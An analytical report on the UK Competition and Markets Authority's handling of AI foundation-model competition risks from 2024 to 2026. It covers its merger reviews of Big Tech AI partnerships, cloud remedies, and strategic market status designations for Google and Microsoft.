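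In *UK Antitrust Enforcer Outlines Growing Concerns for AI Foundation Model Markets*, the law firm Cooley reminded its clients that the CMA can review a deal once one company gains "material influence" over another, which can come from a small shareholding, a board seat or a commercial agreement. It advised companies to assess the regulatory risk early and to be ready to explain how a deal would help competition. It also thought that agreements restricting hiring could attract enforcement.

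Cooley expected the CMA's report to lead to more scrutiny and enforcement in the EU and the US. As evidence that authorities there were already acting, it cited the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and a statement by Olivier Guersent, the top competition official at the European Commission, that the EU's Digital Markets Act would take account of AI in the services it regulated. This evidence supports the prediction of more scrutiny, but not the idea that the CMA would cause it.

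The firm went too far in saying that the CMA would "likely" use its coming powers to designate key AI companies, since the CMA had not yet chosen what to investigate.

Cooley's one clear objection was that the CMA mentioned the benefits of partnerships only in passing. The speech partly addressed this, but Cardell's four factors were all reasons for more concern about a deal, and she did not list features that would reduce it.

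### What companies were to do with the principles

The six principles were voluntary, but Cooley expected the CMA to use them as a benchmark in enforcement and told AI companies to consult them when planning strategy. Marinova was more approving in her working paper for George Washington University's Competition & Innovation Lab. She considered the revised principles more robust than the originals, called the CMA's work "balanced and forward-thinking", and thought its factors for judging partnerships fitted existing British merger control. She added that competition policy would not be enough without other kinds of regulation.

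Marinova discussed the CMA's two reports, not the speech, and described their concerns more than she tested them. She also said the access principle would let small businesses and consumers use AI technologies, but the CMA's principle was narrower and concerned developers' access to inputs.

Companies also found the CMA's principles hard to interpret. In February 2025, Open Loop, a policy programme that Meta created and ran with the consultancy Accenture, reported on how 14 UK organisations saw the principles. They ranged from start-ups to multinationals and included a county council. Fewer than half had been aware of the principles, although those that knew of them welcomed them. The participants found the wording ambiguous and did not know how to put it into practice, or whether the CMA would hold the principles against them in an enforcement case.

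Fourteen organisations is a very small sample, and Meta had an interest in the result because it was one of the six companies whose partnerships Cardell had counted. Open Loop made some recommendations that would suit Meta, asking the CMA to encourage the use of open models, which Meta publishes, and to review partnerships faster. Its requests for a glossary and for guidance tailored to each role in the value chain are easier to accept at face value. Cardell had urged firms to align their practices with the principles but had not explained how they could tell whether they had done so. Accenture's foreword to the report refers to seven principles, although the CMA had cut them to six ten months earlier.

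## What the CMA did about the three risks, April 2024 to December 2026

Cardell had promised to "step up" merger reviews, and the CMA began within a fortnight. On 24 April 2024 it invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Microsoft's hiring from Inflection, as SCL's *CMA seeks views on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024) reported. It was already reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and in July it added Alphabet's with Anthropic. It closed all five reviews without blocking or changing any of the deals. It went further on search, phones and office software, where the new digital markets law gave it powers beyond merger control.

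### Five partnership reviews

The CMA has to establish that a deal is legally a merger before it can ask whether the deal harms competition. One company must have gained enough control over another business. That business must also have enough turnover in the UK, or the two together must supply more than 25% of some product or service. If the deal is already complete, the CMA normally has four months to act. If the CMA finds that it has no jurisdiction, it stops without deciding whether the deal is harmful.

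UK law recognises three levels of control. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to affect another company's policy. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice, and legal control usually means owning a majority of the votes. A company that moves up a level creates a new merger, which the CMA can review.

| Deal | Decision | Was it legally a merger? | Finding on competition |
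|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No: Microsoft had no material influence | None |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes: Microsoft had in effect acquired a business | No realistic prospect of substantial harm |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No: UK turnover and share of supply were too low | None |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No: Google had no material influence | None |
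| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No: Microsoft's influence had not become control | None |

The Mistral review was the shortest. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), the formal inquiry opened on 16 May and closed the next day. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024) explains that the CMA did not think Microsoft's agreements were significant enough to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft. The law firm Weil found the decision useful because the CMA had set out how it would decide whether a contract, rather than a shareholding, gives one company influence over another.

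Inflection is the only case in which the CMA got as far as considering harm. Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team and taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The CMA reasoned in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* that the development team is the core of any business that makes models or chatbots, so hiring a team with the relevant know-how may count as a merger even if no other assets change hands. Cardell had warned in Washington about hiring that works like a takeover, and this decision established that the CMA could review such hiring.

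The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits and had failed to build a lasting audience. Pi stood out for its emotional intelligence, but rivals did not see this as much of a threat and could have copied it if users had come to value it. When the CMA applied the 25% test, it counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business, reasoning that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI.

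Anthropic was one of the most important AI developers in the world, but it did too little business in the UK for the merger rules to apply. In the Amazon case, the CMA therefore never had to decide whether Amazon had influence over it.

The OpenAI review was the longest. The CMA opened it in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reappointed him four days later. Microsoft may have played an important part in his return, so the CMA wanted to know whether the company's influence over OpenAI had grown into control. The CMA worried that, with control, Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rivals in cloud computing and office software, which is close to the argument in Cardell's speech.

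Fifteen months later, the CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had only "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI. It gave particular weight to changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computing power. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier, but in January 2025 it announced that it had accepted a right of first refusal on most new capacity instead. It also let OpenAI pursue Stargate, a data centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that had an initial budget of $100 billion.

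The CMA thought Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but it was too late to review that change. Its merger staff had seen no reason to investigate in 2019, when AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent them a note about its latest agreement with OpenAI, and they again decided not to investigate because Microsoft's influence had probably not changed. This is a better example of a missed opportunity than any Cardell gave in Washington, though it would have been hard to show in 2019 that the deal threatened British consumers.

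The CMA stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns. The campaign group Foxglove still criticised the decision, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that some critics suspected government pressure for growth had influenced it. The suspicion is understandable because the government had replaced the CMA's chair six weeks before the decision, but the CMA had let the other four deals through before that change, three of them also for lack of jurisdiction.

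Merger control was poorly suited to Cardell's third risk. She was worried about the combined effect that more than 90 links might have, but the law required the CMA to assess each deal separately and ask how much that deal had changed.

### A joint statement, then a push for growth

In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission and the two US competition agencies issued a joint statement on AI. Its shared principles were fair dealing, interoperability and choice. The agencies also warned that firms might concentrate control of key inputs or extend their market power into AI, as Advanced Television reported. They said that if such risks materialised, they would have to act before the harm became entrenched or irreversible. Three other agencies now backed Cardell's argument about timing, but the statement created no new powers.

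The US inquiry into AI partnerships ended in January 2025 with a report by Federal Trade Commission staff. The staff thought the deals could affect other developers' access to computing power and skilled people, make it more expensive for an AI developer to change cloud provider, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers they backed. These concerns overlap heavily with Cardell's. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

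That same month the UK government removed Marcus Bokkerink as the CMA's chair. Lesh writes in *CMA’s Google crackdown will put the UK’s AI revolution on hold* that the government was concerned the CMA was not focused enough on growth. Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's UK business, replaced him, at first on an interim basis.

Cardell stayed on as chief executive, but her emphasis changed. The CMA began to describe its approach in terms of pace, predictability, proportionality and process. When the CMA announced its plans for cloud computing and business software in March 2026, Cardell said it was using its digital powers in a "flexible, pragmatic way". She also said it was "getting ahead of emerging issues", and mentioned AI's rapid spread through everyday office software. She still believed in acting early, but had become more willing to accept voluntary changes from companies.

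### Voluntary steps on cloud computing

The CMA's main work on critical inputs was its cloud market investigation, which ended in July 2025. The panel found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. It shared Ofcom's concern that customers had difficulty switching providers, and blamed technical barriers and egress fees, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. The panel also found that Microsoft reduced competition through its terms for running its business software on other companies' clouds.

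The panel imposed no remedies but recommended that the CMA use its new digital markets powers to investigate whether the two companies had strategic market status (SMS) in cloud services. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open that investigation for the time being. Amazon and Microsoft had agreed to lower egress fees and make their services work better with other clouds, and the board said it would review their progress in six months. Gurr recused himself from the decision. The problem of Microsoft's licensing terms passed to a separate investigation into its business software.

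These steps deal with only part of the first risk. They make it easier for cloud customers, including AI developers, to leave a provider or use two at once. But they don't affect who gets scarce chips, whether large firms sign exclusive deals for data, or whether challengers can keep their researchers.

### Search, phones and office software

Cardell had named search, mobile ecosystems and productivity software as possible subjects for the new powers, and the CMA later investigated all of them. The powers took effect in January 2025, and the CMA opened three SMS investigations that month, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. Cardell had forecast three or four in the first year. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. It opened a fourth investigation in May 2026.

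Google's search designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer queries in AI-written text. The CMA left out the Gemini assistant for the time being. In January 2026 it proposed four sets of rules for Google search, two of which bore directly on AI. One would require Google to rank results fairly, including in its AI answers, and the other would let publishers keep their content out of those answers. The CMA imposed three conduct requirements in June, according to its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*, and consulted again in September on user choice. The three therefore probably included both AI rules.

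The publisher rule matters for inputs as well as for search. Most publishers need to appear in Google's results, so Google can obtain material for its AI answers on terms that a challenger could not get. This is a fairly clear case of a firm using its existing market position to gain an advantage in AI, which was Cardell's main concern.

The CMA has done much less about AI on phones. It has worked on app stores, payments, browsers and connected devices, and has accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on app distribution. It says it is monitoring AI adoption on mobile platforms and will consider whether to do more.

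The fourth investigation, into Microsoft's business software, comes closest to Cardell's second risk. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) estimates that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on this software at work. The investigation covers office software, operating systems for personal computers and servers, databases, and security software. The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft's bundles, default settings or technical restrictions kept customers from choosing other products, and how far Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, should fall within any designation.

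An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) gave the CMA the most detailed account of how this might hurt Copilot's rivals. An assistant is only as useful as the work it can see, the company argued, and in British organisations that work is often in Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft products. It made three main complaints:

- Microsoft gives Copilot better access to emails, documents and meetings than it gives competing assistants, and some of the access open to outsiders requires the customer to buy a Copilot licence.
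- Copilot has a more prominent place inside Office applications than any add-on can get.
- Most business subscriptions include a basic version, Copilot Chat, at no extra cost, so a customer may be using it before considering an alternative.

The company asked the CMA to require Microsoft's own AI products to use only the connections available to everyone, which would give Microsoft a reason to keep those connections good. The company competes with Copilot, so it has an interest in the result, but its claims are specific enough for the CMA to check.

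Microsoft disagrees. A spokesperson said that all its products, including Copilot, were "open and interoperable" and that customers could use them alongside competing services (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). In its June submission, Microsoft (2026) said the investigation would show that it operated in a "vigorously competitive environment".

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft across all five kinds of software. *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the CMA attributed Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when they try to switch. The CMA had not decided whether Copilot's rivals were at an unfair disadvantage, and planned to gather more evidence.

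Google and the Open Cloud Coalition supported the proposal, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Microsoft replied that the scope was too broad and that commercial success was not evidence of entrenched market power. The CMA published the responses on 2 December and has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

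Designation would not by itself change anything for Copilot or its rivals, because the CMA would have to consult on each conduct requirement before imposing it. The earliest it could impose one would be nearly three years after the speech. But the CMA would not need to prove that Microsoft had already done harm, because it can also use conduct requirements to prevent harm. Cardell did not have that option in 2024 under merger control or ordinary competition law.

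### The market in late 2026

By December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of these three, only Google was among the six companies whose partnerships Cardell had counted, so the incumbents that worried her had not shut everyone else out of building models.

But Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on those companies for money and computing power. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor at the time of the CMA's decision, and its revenue in the 2024 financial year was about $245 billion, against roughly $3.5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic, already backed by Amazon and Google, committed in November 2025 to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in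 Anthropic, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion.

The web that Cardell described had therefore grown larger but less exclusive. OpenAI can now get computing power from Oracle as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic can choose between three big cloud companies, so one incumbent would find it harder to hold either of them back. But the same few companies now stand to profit whichever developer wins, which may give them less reason to compete hard with the developers they finance.

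Open models from Meta, Mistral and Chinese developers including DeepSeek and Alibaba widen the choice further. A business that uses one doesn't depend on the developer's prices or goodwill. But it still needs computing power, which it may well rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If it wants an assistant that can read its staff's Outlook emails, it also needs Microsoft's cooperation, whether the model is open or closed.

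### Too much or too little

Lesh, a policy fellow at the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, thought the CMA was doing too much. He found it ironic to designate Google in search just as chatbots posed the biggest threat it had faced in decades. He recalled that Nokia, Myspace and Internet Explorer had once looked unbeatable, and warned that heavy-handed rules would drive AI investment away from the UK.

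The examples are fair, but Google's difficulties don't count against Cardell's argument, which was that incumbents would have a motive to obstruct AI challengers because AI threatened them. Lesh also dismissed the cloud findings as describing the market before AI, and wrote that Ofcom had referred the market to the CMA in September 2022. Ofcom was only starting its own study in 2022, and the CMA took over in 2023, when ChatGPT was already well known. The CMA panel's task included examining the effect of foundation models.

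The law firm Steptoe (2026) liked the cloud settlement and described the CMA as turning from "ball-breaker to deal-maker". It questioned the Microsoft investigation, thinking the CMA could have negotiated over office software as it had over cloud. It also pointed out that the CMA had lost 20% to 30% of its staff in areas such as cartels and consumer protection, and wanted some of the digital staff to move there. ITIF's *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) also praised the CMA for deciding against an SMS investigation, evidently into cloud services.

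Others thought the CMA was too timid. Macfarlanes wrote in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) that the decision not to pursue cloud cases was likely to raise the question of whether the CMA was under-using its new powers. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, an industry group, wanted binding rules on Microsoft "without delay". It expected AI to speed up customers' move to the cloud and feared they would finish moving before they could freely choose a provider.

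The anonymous AI company was particularly sceptical of voluntary promises, which give a regulator less to enforce than binding ones. It pointed out that Microsoft had broken even a legally binding commitment to show users a choice of browsers, for which the European Commission fined it €561 million in 2013.

The CMA replies that voluntary changes can benefit customers sooner than a formal process would, and that it can still use its formal powers if those changes fall short. Cardell said in March 2026 that talks with Amazon and Microsoft had brought "real progress" and that she expected more from both. In October the CMA reviewed their progress, set out the steps they had taken and concluded that they could do more (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on two of the remaining technical obstacles, but it did not reopen the question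 of an SMS investigation into cloud services.
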